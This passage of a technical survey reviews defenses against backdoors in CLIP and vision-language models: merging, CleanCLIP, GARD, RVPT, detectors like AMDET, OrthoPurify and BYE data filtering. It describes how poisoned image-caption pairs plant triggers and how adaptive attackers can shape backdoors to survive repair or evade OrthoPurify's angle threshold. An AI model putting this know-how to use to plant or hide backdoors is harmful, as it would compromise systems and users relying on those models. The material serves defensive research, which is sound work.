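Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who enlarges the backdoor's components in advance so that they survive the weakening. Making them 1.5 times as large reduced the model's accuracy on emotions to 48.3%, which a user would notice. With components 1.2 times as large, the average ASR after repair was 8.6% on one task and 11.1% on another. A more worrying attacker would train a backdoor whose weight update is unlike any in the pool, but this attack remains untested.

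### Merging with a clean model

Merging combines the suspect model's weights with those of another model of the same architecture. The defender needs this other model, or enough clean data to train it, but does not need to know the trigger.

The simplest form is a weighted average. Suppose that both models come from the same base weights $W_0$, that each has learned the same task through an update of about $T$, and that the suspect one also contains a backdoor update $B$. If the clean model has a share $\lambda$ in the average, the result is

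$$(1-\lambda)(W_0+T+B) + \lambda(W_0+T) = W_0 + T + (1-\lambda)B$$

If the clean model has also learned the task, averaging the two models equally preserves the task update $T$ in full and halves the backdoor update $B$. The ASR may fall by more or less than half, because a trigger that only just produces the target behaviour may stop working, while a stronger one may still work every time. If the clean model has not learned the task, averaging weakens $T$ as much as $B$.

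Fine-mixing, an early merging method, mixes the backdoored model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean data set to recover performance on the task. Arora and colleagues later proposed merging several models trained for the same task. This requires no training, but a defender may not be able to find several suitable models.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a customer who sent a pretrained model and training data to an outside company and received a fine-tuned model back. The customer trains another copy of the pretrained model on less than 10% of the data and merges it with the model they received. LETHE also looks up key words from each prompt in a lexical database and adds short explanations of them, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. The longer prompts add some computation to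 every query.

Chen and colleagues report that, in tests on five models including GPT-J and Llama 2, LETHE reduced the ASR of advanced attacks by up to 98% and maintained accuracy on clean inputs. The same group got much less consistent results in 2026, when they used LETHE as a baseline for ProtoPurify. Over the same 20 combinations of task and attack, LETHE left average ASRs of about 26% on Llama-3-8B and 36% on Mistral-7B, with individual results ranging from 0.3% to 85.8%. In one Llama test, it reduced the ASR to 6.6% but also reduced accuracy from 60% to 9.5%.

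## Repairing models that match images with text

A backdoored model like CLIP places any image containing the trigger close to the attacker's caption. It learns this from the contrastive loss, which rewards placing images near their own captions.

For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $v_j$ and $t_j$ be the embeddings (the encoders' outputs) of image $j$ and its caption, scaled to length 1. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_j^{\top}t_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_j^{\top}t_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{v_j^{\top}t_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_k^{\top}t_j/\tau}}\right]$$

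where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. The attacker adds the trigger to pictures of many different things and captions each one "a photo of a banana" or similar. These pictures have only the trigger in common, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to place anything with the trigger near the word "banana". Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, reached an ASR of 95.26% with 75 such pairs among 3 million. In one of their backdoored models, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its triggered copy was only 0.19, compared with 0.80 in a clean model.

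*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that developers usually build CLIP into larger systems as a frozen encoder. One backdoored encoder can therefore affect search engines, classifiers and models that write about images.

### Why a search over classes falls short

Neural Cleanse and the class-conditional polarizer test every class as a possible target, but CLIP has no fixed list of classes. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that the backdoor may affect several related words, which makes the real target harder to identify.

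InverTune finds the backdoor's target class with one search instead of one per class. It computes a single perturbation that disrupts the model's predictions on all images, then picks the class whose share of predictions rises most. In a model with a "mushroom" backdoor, that share rose by 97 percentage points for "mushroom" and by 2 for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. InverTune then reconstructs a trigger for the target class and fine-tunes only the neurons that respond to it. Against BadCLIP, an attack that optimises a small patch specifically for CLIP, it reduced the attack success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which the closest caption names the right one of 1,000 classes, fell from 58.32% to 55.25%.

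InverTune still chooses the target from those 1,000 names, so it would miss any target outside the list. It can also pick the wrong name from the list. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) replaced BadCLIP's patch with a trigger spread over the whole image. InverTune then identified the target as "screen" instead of "banana" and left an ASR of 72.62%. When they gave it the correct target, the ASR fell to 3.45%.

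### Fine-tuning on clean image-text pairs

CleanCLIP avoids guessing the target, but it trains the whole model on a large amount of clean data. Bansal and colleagues first tried fine-tuning on clean data with the contrastive loss alone. As with language models, this did little to change the response to the trigger. On a small CLIP model trained on 3 million pairs, the attack success rate of a BadNets patch fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%.

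CleanCLIP adds a loss that trains each encoder separately. The defender makes an altered copy of every image and caption, for example by changing an image's colours or replacing words with synonyms. With $\tilde v_j$ and $\tilde t_j$ as the embeddings of the copies, the losses are

$$L_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_j^{\top}\tilde v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_j^{\top}\tilde v_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{t_j^{\top}\tilde t_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{t_j^{\top}\tilde t_k/\tau}}\right]$$

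$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}$$

The new loss term groups images by how similar they look, without using captions. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target's caption. Used alone, the term reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.9%, but accuracy fell from 19.06% to 13.05% because the image and text encoders became less aligned. Using both the new and original terms with 100,000 clean image-caption pairs gave an ASR of 10.46% and an accuracy of 18.10%.

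The more realistic test used OpenAI's CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. Bansal and colleagues backdoored it by fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Training on 250,000 clean pairs then reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, keep CleanCLIP's loss and choose the clean data more carefully. Their method, EftCLIP, compares the suspect model with a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture:

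1. The suspect model lists the objects it recognises in an image. If the image contains the trigger, the attacker's target, such as "umbrella", comes first.
2. The segmentation model tries to find each listed object. It finds no umbrella, so the mismatch exposes a possible trigger.
3. The defender records which labels occur alongside triggers and how often, and builds a fine-tuning set with more clean pairs for those labels.
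4. The defender fine-tunes all the weights with CleanCLIP's settings.

On the CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, EftCLIP reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 13.87% and accuracy from 58.4% to 58.2%. This looks slightly better than CleanCLIP, but the comparison may not be fair. The figures for CleanCLIP and the poisoned model are identical to those Bansal and colleagues published for a "banana" backdoor, while Hossain and colleagues targeted "umbrella". Like DUP, EftCLIP needs inputs that contain the trigger, so it is of little use for a freshly downloaded model. In the detection tests, Hossain and colleagues supplied 500 or 1,000 triggered images, and the method recognised 87% to 90% of them.

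The method is efficient mainly compared with retraining from scratch. It fine-tunes on 100,000 or 250,000 image-text pairs, as many as CleanCLIP uses, and adds a segmentation step.

### Perturbations that need no target

The repair that Wang and colleagues propose, GARD, comes closer to the neural polarizer. It also alternates between perturbing clean images and training the model to withstand the perturbations, but it updates the model's own weights and does not choose a target. For each clean image $x$, it makes two altered versions:

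- In $x^{g}$, every pixel may change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.
- In $x^{p}$, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels replaces the centre of the image.

A six-step search adjusts each version to move the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. With $f$ as the image encoder, the model then trains on

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.8\big[1-\cos(f(x^{g}),f(x))\big] + 0.8\big[1-\cos(f(x^{p}),f(x))\big]$$

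where the embedding of the clean image, $f(x)$, stays fixed as the point to return to.

Both versions of the search are needed because they expose different backdoors. For BadVision, an attack with a faint trigger over the whole image, the search over all pixels raised the target's probability by 30.61 percentage points, while the patch raised it by 0.03. For BadCLIP, the patch raised it by 3.43 points and the search over all pixels by 0.11. When Wang and colleagues left out the patch term, BadCLIP's ASR stayed at 99.84%, and when they left out the all-pixel term, BadVision's stayed at 36.63%. The patch does not have to match the trigger closely, since BadCLIP's real trigger was a quarter of the patch's area and in a corner.

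The next table shows their results for CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, a 12-layer vision transformer. PAR, from *Perturb and Recover* (2024), pushes both encoders' embeddings away from those of the poisoned model until they reach a set distance, while $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ restores normal behaviour. CleanCLIP and PAR used 500,000 clean pairs, InverTune 50,000 images and GARD 20,000. Each cell gives ASR, then accuracy, in percent.

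| Attack | No repair | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.92 / 60.03 | 31.46 / 54.91 | 41.16 / 54.66 | 6.10 / 57.29 | 0.10 / 59.36 |
| Blended | 99.86 / 60.18 | 0.12 / 54.94 | 0.08 / 51.59 | 1.98 / 58.33 | 0.01 / 59.23 |
| SIG | 99.55 / 60.08 | 7.96 / 55.24 | 43.16 / 54.77 | 9.91 / 58.57 | 0.88 / 57.61 |
| BadEncoder | 99.38 / 62.94 | 0.04 / 55.32 | 0.07 / 51.63 | 0.49 / 58.61 | 0.05 / 61.66 |
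| BadCLIP | 99.94 / 60.58 | 77.48 / 54.78 | 19.59 / 53.70 | 4.70 / 57.98 | 0.82 / 61.01 |
| BadVision | 99.56 / 61.30 | 18.35 / 54.96 | 11.81 / 51.94 | 55.70 / 57.15 | 0.63 / 60.39 |

When all the methods used the same 20,000 images, CleanCLIP and PAR still left ASRs above 77% against BadNets, BadCLIP and BadVision, so better data does not explain GARD's low ASRs. GARD's accuracy is harder to judge because it trained on labelled ImageNet images and the test also used ImageNet, while CleanCLIP and PAR trained on captioned web pictures. In a test of matching images with captions, for which GARD also trained on web pictures, its clean accuracy was lower than CleanCLIP's for all six attacks.

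On one RTX 4090 GPU, GARD took 42.5 minutes and CleanCLIP took 215 minutes, but CleanCLIP processed 25 times as many examples. GARD therefore took about five times as long per example, presumably because of its two searches.

The fine-tuning data has to be almost free of poisoned images. Adding a single triggered image with the target's label to the 20,000 clean ones raised BadCLIP's ASR after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. Accuracy barely changed, so the defender would have had no warning. Too little data also weakens the repair. With 1,000 images, BadVision's ASR was still 87.59%.

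Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attackers, and after repair with GARD, both had attack success rates below 1%. One attacker trained the backdoor to survive simulated repairs, but each simulation had only two updates, compared with about 3,100 in the real repair. An attacker with more computing power could simulate much more of the repair.

These results matter for the filtering layer because untargeted perturbations were unreliable in the polarizer's tests. GARD may do better because it also searches for patches and restores the whole embedding, not just the correct label. Generating new perturbations during fine-tuning also seems to help, since the average ASR was still 53% when Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on one fixed perturbation. A filtering layer for CLIP could train on GARD's two perturbation terms, which need neither labels nor a list of classes, but this combination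 appears to be untested.

### Trained vectors in a frozen encoder

The closest published relative of a filtering layer for CLIP is repulsive visual prompt tuning, or RVPT. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, freeze the whole model and add 50 trained vectors to the image encoder's tokens at each of its last nine layers. These vectors are called visual prompts, although they contain no words. In ViT-B/32, each vector has 768 numbers, which makes

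$$9 \times 50 \times 768 = 345{,}600$$

trained parameters, or 0.27% of the number that CleanCLIP trains.

The defender needs labelled images from the task, usually 16 per class. CLIP classifies an image from the activation of one special token. Let $c_i^{d}$ be that activation after layer $d$ for image $i$ with the prompts in place, and $o_i^{d}$ the activation without them. Let $s_{y_i}(x_i)$ be the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is

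$$L = -\sum_i \log s_{y_i}(x_i) + \frac{2}{9}\sum_i\sum_{d=4}^{12}\cos\big(c_i^{d},\,o_i^{d}\big)$$

The left term keeps the classifications correct, while the right term pushes the activations as far as possible from their original values, so only features that help with classification are likely to remain. The trigger doesn't help classify clean images, because none of them contain it.

This repelling term accounts for nearly all of the defense's effect. With ordinary prompt tuning, which omits the term, BadCLIP's ASR was 98.14%. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on web captions, the term lowered the ASR from 92.50% to 18.23%. Their method doesn't need to search for perturbations, so each training step is simple.

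The results on ImageNet, again as ASR and then accuracy in percent, were:

| Attack | No repair | CleanCLIP | RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.69 / 63.04 | 23.79 / 57.91 | 0.05 / 62.76 |
| Blended | 98.52 / 62.64 | 0.25 / 57.69 | 0.02 / 62.36 |
| ISSBA | 60.01 / 61.72 | 15.62 / 59.20 | 0.01 / 61.92 |
| WaNet | 87.18 / 62.42 | 11.10 / 59.07 | 0.03 / 62.48 |
| TrojVQA | 99.75 / 62.81 | 85.64 / 58.22 | 0.11 / 62.63 |
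| BadCLIP | 99.83 / 61.33 | 89.70 / 57.55 | 2.76 / 61.81 |

Fine-tuning on one image per class nearly eliminated the BadNets and Blended backdoors, and eight per class brought BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. The defender does not need images of the attacker's target, since BadCLIP's ASR was 3.39% without them. Training took 45 minutes and 3.4 GB of GPU memory, compared with almost four hours and 17.6 GB for CleanCLIP. Training on OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog photographs in 37 breeds, took just over two minutes.

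RVPT can discard features that another task needs. After tuning on ImageNet, a model backdoored with BadCLIP dropped from 65.49% to 57.37% accuracy on art and cartoons (ImageNet-R), and from 30.80% to 16.84% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult. CleanCLIP kept accuracy on ImageNet-A at 25.52%. RVPT therefore suits a defender with one known task better than one who wants to keep CLIP's general abilities. *Neural Antidote* (2025) proposes another prompt-based repair for CLIP, which tunes prompts class by class.

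The prompts, like a filtering layer, leave the backdoor in the frozen weights. They also slow the model down more than a single inserted matrix would. ViT-B/32 normally processes 50 tokens per image, so 50 prompts double the number of tokens in nine of its 12 layers. Five prompts per layer still cut the success rate of every tested attack to below 5%, so using five would be a better choice for a service with many users.

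Repairing the encoder can also protect a larger model built on it. Zhang and colleagues put a backdoored CLIP encoder into LLaVA-1.5-13B, which then named the attacker's target in 95.12% of its captions for triggered images. With RVPT, none did, but the BLEU score for clean images, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 6.22 to 4.51. If the backdoor is in LLaVA's connector instead, changes on the image side may not help much. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that distorting the pixels of triggered images lowered the ASR in backdoored CLIP models but barely did so in LLaVA.

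### Deciding whether to repair

All these repairs reduce accuracy somewhat or take time, so a defender would want to check first whether the model has a backdoor. A detector for CLIP has to search more places than one for classifiers.

A backdoor can hide in the small network that some users train to adapt CLIP to a task. This network generates part of each class's caption from the image, while both encoders stay frozen. A company that trains the network for a customer can put a backdoor in it, and comparing the encoders with the originals won't reveal it. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) looks for such backdoors using 1,000 unlabelled photographs unrelated to the task. For each candidate class, it searches for one faint perturbation that makes the model assign all the photographs to that class. If such a perturbation is much easier to find for one class than for the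 others, the model probably has a backdoor.

The method correctly classified 47 of 50 models as backdoored or clean. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse ranked backdoored models above clean ones no more often than chance, because it searches for a small patch and most of these triggers cover the whole image. The method still has to search through a list of classes. Jindal and colleagues used a list of 50 that always included the real target, which a defender might not think to include. The perturbation it finds can also be used to repair the model. Fine-tuning on perturbed images with correct labels reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 10% and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

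The text encoder can have a backdoor too, with a word or phrase as the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, who are not the group behind GARD, found that such a trigger draws the attention of all the other tokens in the prompt, so that their activations become nearly identical. Their detector, AMDET, inserts an unknown vector after the start of ordinary prompts and adjusts it until it has three effects:

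- The activations of all the tokens become alike.
- The encoder's output moves away from its normal output for the prompt.
- The output differs from that of a trusted model given the same vector.

The detector then has to rule out false alarms, because even OpenAI's official CLIP has vectors that make it ignore the rest of a prompt. Wang and colleagues call these natural backdoor features. To distinguish these features from real backdoors, they change the vector slightly and measure the loss. The loss around the vector usually forms a smooth bowl in a backdoored model but is uneven in a clean one.

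Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders. It flagged 88.89% of the backdoored ones, and 91.87% of the encoders it flagged had backdoors. A scan took under six minutes on an RTX 4090. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target, but it depends on comparing the encoder with a trusted model. When they left out that comparison, AMDET detected no backdoors.

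The result is less reassuring for a defender who expects most models to be clean. On one set of CLIP encoders, AMDET flagged 91.67% of the backdoored ones and about 13% of the clean ones, a rate calculated from the published precision. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded encoders had a backdoor, it would flag about 140, of which only about nine would be backdoored. In separate tests of the detector's settings, the thresholds Wang and colleagues had chosen gave a precision of only 75.65%, which implies even more false alarms.

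A false alarm matters little if the repair is quick and harmless, but the repairs described above were never tested on a text trigger alone. They were tested on triggers in images, sometimes combined with a trigger word, and RVPT does not change the text encoder. Since AMDET already requires a trusted version of the model, a defender whose text encoder is flagged may do best to return to that version and repeat the fine-tuning on trusted data.

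## Repairing models that write text about images

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the connector between the image encoder and the language model consists of two matrices with about 21 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model. If an attacker can train only the connector, the backdoor must be in those two matrices, so the defender has far less to repair than a whole language model.

Repairs designed for image classifiers are still the standard recommendation for models that write text about images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, names Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. Yang and colleagues tested fine-pruning and three other existing repairs on two large models and found none of them reliable. Their own repair, OrthoPurify, reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack, but it requires clean original weights for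 the connector.

### How a backdoor changes the connector

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same connector on clean data and on poisoned data, then compared the two weight updates. Like ProtoPurify, they split the update of each matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^{\top}$$

When the matrix's input has a component along the unit vector $v_i$, the update adds a multiple of $a_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$, to the output. Fine-tuning has therefore made the connector respond most to the input features $v_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$.

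The poisoned examples changed the direction of the update without making it noticeably larger, as the sizes $\sigma_i$ were nearly the same with and without the backdoor. Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest input directions of each update. Most of the backdoored update's directions were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but in all six attacks one was more than 70 degrees away. They call this "direction hijacking" because the backdoor takes over a direction that clean fine-tuning would have used for the task.

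These are principal angles, which compare two sets of directions as a whole. Comparing the directions one by one would be misleading, because two updates can respond to the same inputs even when their individual directions differ.

Suppose that the clean update's two main directions are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and that the suspect update's are $v_1=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $v_2=(-0.224,\,0.168,\,0.96)$. The inner products of the suspect directions with the clean ones form the matrix

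$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ -0.224 & 0.168\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of $M$ are the cosines of the principal angles. Here they are 1 and 0.28, so the angles are 0 and 74 degrees. The vector $v_1$ is 53 degrees from $(1,0,0)$ and 37 degrees from $(0,1,0)$, but its principal angle is zero because it lies in the plane that the clean directions span. The vector $v_2$ points mostly out of that plane, so a defender should suspect $v_2$.

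To check that these hijacked directions carry the backdoor, Yang and colleagues deleted them from the update, and the ASR fell to zero. The ASR was also low when they kept only those directions. The backdoor therefore needs both the hijacked directions and the ordinary ones.

### The repair step by step

A defender has no connector that someone trained on the same task with clean data. OrthoPurify uses a rough substitute:

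1. Train the original connector for eight steps on 64 clean examples, 16 at a time.
2. For each matrix, subtract the original weights from the suspect weights and from the briefly trained ones. This gives a suspect update and a clean update.
3. Find the ten strongest input directions of each update.
4. Calculate the principal angles between the two sets.
5. Delete from the suspect update every direction that is more than 50 degrees from the clean set.

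Let the columns of $V_s$ and $V_c$ be the ten directions of the suspect and clean updates. The decomposition in step 4 is

$$V_s^{\top}V_c = P\,\text{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^{\top}$$

and the columns of $V_sP$ are the suspect directions that go with these angles. If $D$ contains the columns with angles above 50 degrees, the repaired matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

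The edit removes only what fine-tuning added along those directions. The original weights respond to them as before.

Eight steps are far too few to learn the task, but enough to show which directions training on it would use. After two steps, the hijacked directions that Yang and colleagues identified had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those they found using a fully trained clean connector. They argue that gradients from similar examples concentrate in the same few directions, so further training mostly makes the update longer. They support this with a bound on the error in the estimated directions, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The bound assumes that the gradients are independent samples from one distribution and that the ten strongest directions stand out clearly from the rest.

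The clean examples do not have to match the attacker's data. The ASR still fell to 0% when the examples came from another set of photographs, had much shorter captions or belonged to a different task. Matching data mainly helps preserve the model's output quality. For one backdoor, the caption score after repair was 126 with matching data and 112 with captions from the other photographs.

The number of directions compared matters more. Comparing three instead of ten left several attacks with a high success rate. A defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot detect this, so Yang and colleagues recommend the largest number that does not reduce performance on clean inputs.

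A control experiment confirmed that the choice of directions matters. OrthoPurify deleted between three and seven directions, depending on the attack, which accounted for 3% to 15% of the update's squared size. Deleting the same number at random left average ASRs of 37% to 71%, with large differences between runs. Deleting the directions closest to the clean ones removed more of the update and made the captions worse, but three of the six backdoors still had ASRs above 70%.

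The repair took 46 seconds on one RTX 3090 GPU. Clean fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 25 minutes on two of these GPUs, and ANP took 2.6 hours.

A defender with the original connector and some clean data could also discard the suspect connector and train a new one. OrthoPurify is worthwhile when the suspect connector has learned something from data the defender does not have. In these tests, the attacker trained on 3,000 examples, so a defender with a few thousand clean examples of the same task might do just as well by training a new connector.

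### Image-classifier repairs on large models

The comparison covered LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B has a more complicated connector, which also feeds image features into several layers of the language model. The models captioned photographs or answered questions about them. Four of the attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet and ISSBA) replaced the whole answer with the attacker's sentence. The other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, inserted the sentence into an otherwise normal answer.

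Yang and colleagues applied every repair only to the connector. They used 1,000 clean examples each for clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning. For ANP, they used 500 on LLaVA and 128 on Qwen, where using more would have taken too much computation.

Each cell in the table gives the ASR in percent, then clean utility, both averaged over the six attacks. For captions, utility is CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and can exceed 100. For questions, it is accuracy in percent.

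| Repair | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 / 120.8 | 97.5 / 72.2 | 99.1 / 62.8 | 99.0 / 84.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.6 / 132.2 | 95.6 / 67.4 | 51.2 / 63.4 | 16.9 / 48.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 26.9 / 125.5 | 47.2 / 67.0 | 43.7 / 62.6 | 51.9 / 85.8 |
| ANP | 53.4 / 123.6 | 53.2 / 37.2 | 99.1 / 57.1 | 98.6 / 84.9 |
| CLP | 32.0 / 116.8 | 49.8 / 65.2 | 97.6 / 52.0 | 97.7 / 83.9 |
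| OrthoPurify | 0 / 126.8 | 0 / 71.3 | 0 / 62.6 | 0 / 83.5 |

On LLaVA, the older repairs worked inconsistently. When the model wrote captions, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 0.59% but left that of Blended at 86.91%. It reduced ISSBA's rate to 16.99% on captions but only to 89.45% on questions. A defender could not have predicted these results from the model or the type of trigger.

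ANP and CLP failed on Qwen, leaving the ASR above 93% in all 24 cases. ANP did not change the ASR on captions for any of the six attacks.

Clean fine-tuning lowered the ASR on Qwen's questions mostly by damaging the model. It reduced the ASR of Blended from 97.46% to 0.20%, but accuracy fell from 83.56% to 8.66%, and a model that can hardly answer questions will rarely give the attacker's answer either. Accuracy stayed intact only for the model attacked with VLOOD, where the ASR was still 93.95%. With ANP, one backdoored model kept an ASR of 99.02% on LLaVA's questions while its accuracy fell to 0.13%.

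OrthoPurify usually kept utility close to its level before the repair. The largest loss was in LLaVA's question answering after the VLOOD attack, where accuracy fell from 70.18% to 61.39%. Each test used 512 triggered images, so a measured attack success rate of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

#### Why the older repairs fail here

Yang and colleagues measured how much of the update's squared size along the hijacked directions remained after each repair. The older repairs left at least 93% of it, and some increased it, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. This comparison favours OrthoPurify, which is designed to delete those directions. It also does not fully explain the attack success rates, because fine-pruning sometimes stopped an attack almost completely while apparently leaving the directions in place. But it suggests that the older repairs can at best suppress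 the backdoor, not remove it.

The way each repair chooses what to change offers a likely explanation:

- Clean fine-tuning barely changes the connector's response to a trigger that its examples do not contain, for the same reason as in language models.
- Fine-pruning and ANP delete individual neurons, but a direction can be spread over all of them. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, deleting a tenth of them removes only about a tenth of its squared size.
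- CLP looks for channels that amplify their input unusually strongly. The backdoored and clean updates had almost the same singular values, so there may be no such channel to find.

ANP's basic idea may still be useful. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that slightly disturbing a backdoored connector causes an unusually large increase in its errors on clean data, which is the kind of fragility that ANP looks for. The paper's repair method, PSR, uses this fragility to choose suspicious channels and then restores their original weights. ANP instead deletes what it finds, so on a large model the deletion may be a bigger problem than the search.

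Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, give a more practical reason. Most classifier repairs assume that the defender can change every weight and has clean validation data, but people adapting these large models usually keep the encoder and language model frozen.

The comparison is limited because Yang and colleagues adapted the older methods themselves, and the results of such methods depend heavily on their settings, as ANP's did on CIFAR-10. Better settings might improve some of the results, but a defender without the trigger could not find those settings.

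### Backdoors outside the connector

OrthoPurify can compare updates to any matrices, so Yang and colleagues also tried it on backdoors in other parts of the model. When the attacker had fine-tuned all 7.06 billion parameters of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the repair reduced the ASR of BadNets and TrojVLM from 100% to 0% and slightly improved the captions. It had the same effect on LLaVA-1.5-13B with a backdoor in the connector. For a connector trained with LoRA, TrojVLM's ASR after repair was 1.56%.

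The full-model repair takes much more memory because the defender may have to train all the original model's weights for the eight steps. The 46-second repair on a single GPU applies only to the connector.

Another test of OrthoPurify used BadVision, which puts the backdoor only in the image encoder. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.88% to 6.84%. Some of the remainder is measurement error, since the test also counted 2.73% of clean images as successful attacks. OrthoPurify also repaired a CLIP model that classified ImageNet photographs. The ASR of BadNets fell from 95.29% to 0%, and accuracy stayed at about 71%. InverTune and GARD each lowered CLIP's accuracy somewhat against most attacks, but unlike OrthoPurify, they don't need the model's original weights.

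An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. At the default threshold of 50 degrees, backdoors trained this way kept ASRs above 90%. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees stopped them all but reduced the caption score by up to nine points. Backdoors pushed even closer to the clean directions failed even without repair. This test covered only BadNets on LLaVA. The defender cannot tell from clean data that 50 degrees is too high, so it is safer to start with the lowest threshold that keeps clean utility acceptable.

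Yang and colleagues suggest applying OrthoPurify as a precaution even when nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor. On four clean models, it improved utility in three and reduced LLaVA's question-answering accuracy from 71.03% to 66.93%, a larger drop than the "negligible degradation" they describe. It also found directions to delete in every clean model, so a large angle is not evidence of a backdoor.

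### Without the original weights

OrthoPurify changes only the difference between the suspect weights and the original ones. If $W_0$ is the original matrix, the repaired one is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta W\,(I - DD^{\top})$$

Anything in $W_0$ survives, including any backdoor from pretraining. The clean update does not help, because its training also starts from $W_0$. PSR has the same limitation, since it restores channels to their original values. The original weights are usually available for a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, but not for a model whose developer published only the final weights.

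A defender who knows the trigger may not need the model's original weights. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the defender fine-tunes a backdoored CLIP model on a few triggered examples and uses the resulting change in the weights, called a "trigger vector", to cancel the backdoor. The change is measured from the suspect model, so the method should not need an earlier version. It was designed for models like CLIP, and whether it works on a connector is an open question.

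If the encoder and the language model match trusted published versions, the defender can train a new connector from random weights. This takes many more captioned images than OrthoPurify's 64 and discards what the old connector learned. If the backdoor might be anywhere in the model, the defender can only use repairs such as clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning, which were unreliable even on the connector. CROW and Locphylax need no original weights either, but their developers tested them on text triggers in language models.

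### Cleaning the fine-tuning data

A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data can trust the original model but not the data. It can remove the poisoned examples and train again instead of repairing the finished model.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, find those examples with a model trained on all the data, poison included. They noticed that a patch in the image draws the model's attention away from everything else. Their method, BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"), measures this with entropy. If $a_t$ is the share of attention that image token $t$ receives when the model starts its answer, the entropy is

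$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log a_t$$

LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens per image. The entropy of its attention is 6.4 when spread evenly over all of them and 1.4 when spread evenly over only four. BYE selects the layers in which the training examples form two clearly separate groups, averages each example's entropy over those layers and discards the low-entropy group. The company then fine-tunes the original model again on the remaining examples. BYE needs no clean data, but it takes two training runs and a pass over the whole data set.

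Rong and colleagues tested BYE on four data sets in which 10% of the examples contained a small black square. After retraining on the filtered data, the attack success rate was at most 1.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 7% and 12% for InternVL2.5-8B. Performance on clean inputs hardly changed.

The share of poisoned examples that BYE caught predicted the final ASR poorly. On a set of 10,000 captioned photographs, BYE missed about 200 of 1,000 poisoned examples, but LLaVA's ASR was only 1.4%. On satellite images, it missed about two of 1,000, and InternVL's ASR was 7.18%.

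#### Triggers that do not draw attention to one place

A trigger that covers the whole image need not concentrate the model's attention on a few tokens. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) tested BYE on Blended, which uses such a trigger. With LLaVA-NeXT, BYE discarded clean examples and kept poisoned ones on two of the five data sets. Models retrained on the remaining data gave the attacker's answer to every triggered image and answered none of the clean questions correctly. BYE also did badly on ordinary patch triggers in newer models. On Qwen3-VL, it flagged nearly all the poisoned examples, but only about one in seven flagged examples was poisoned.

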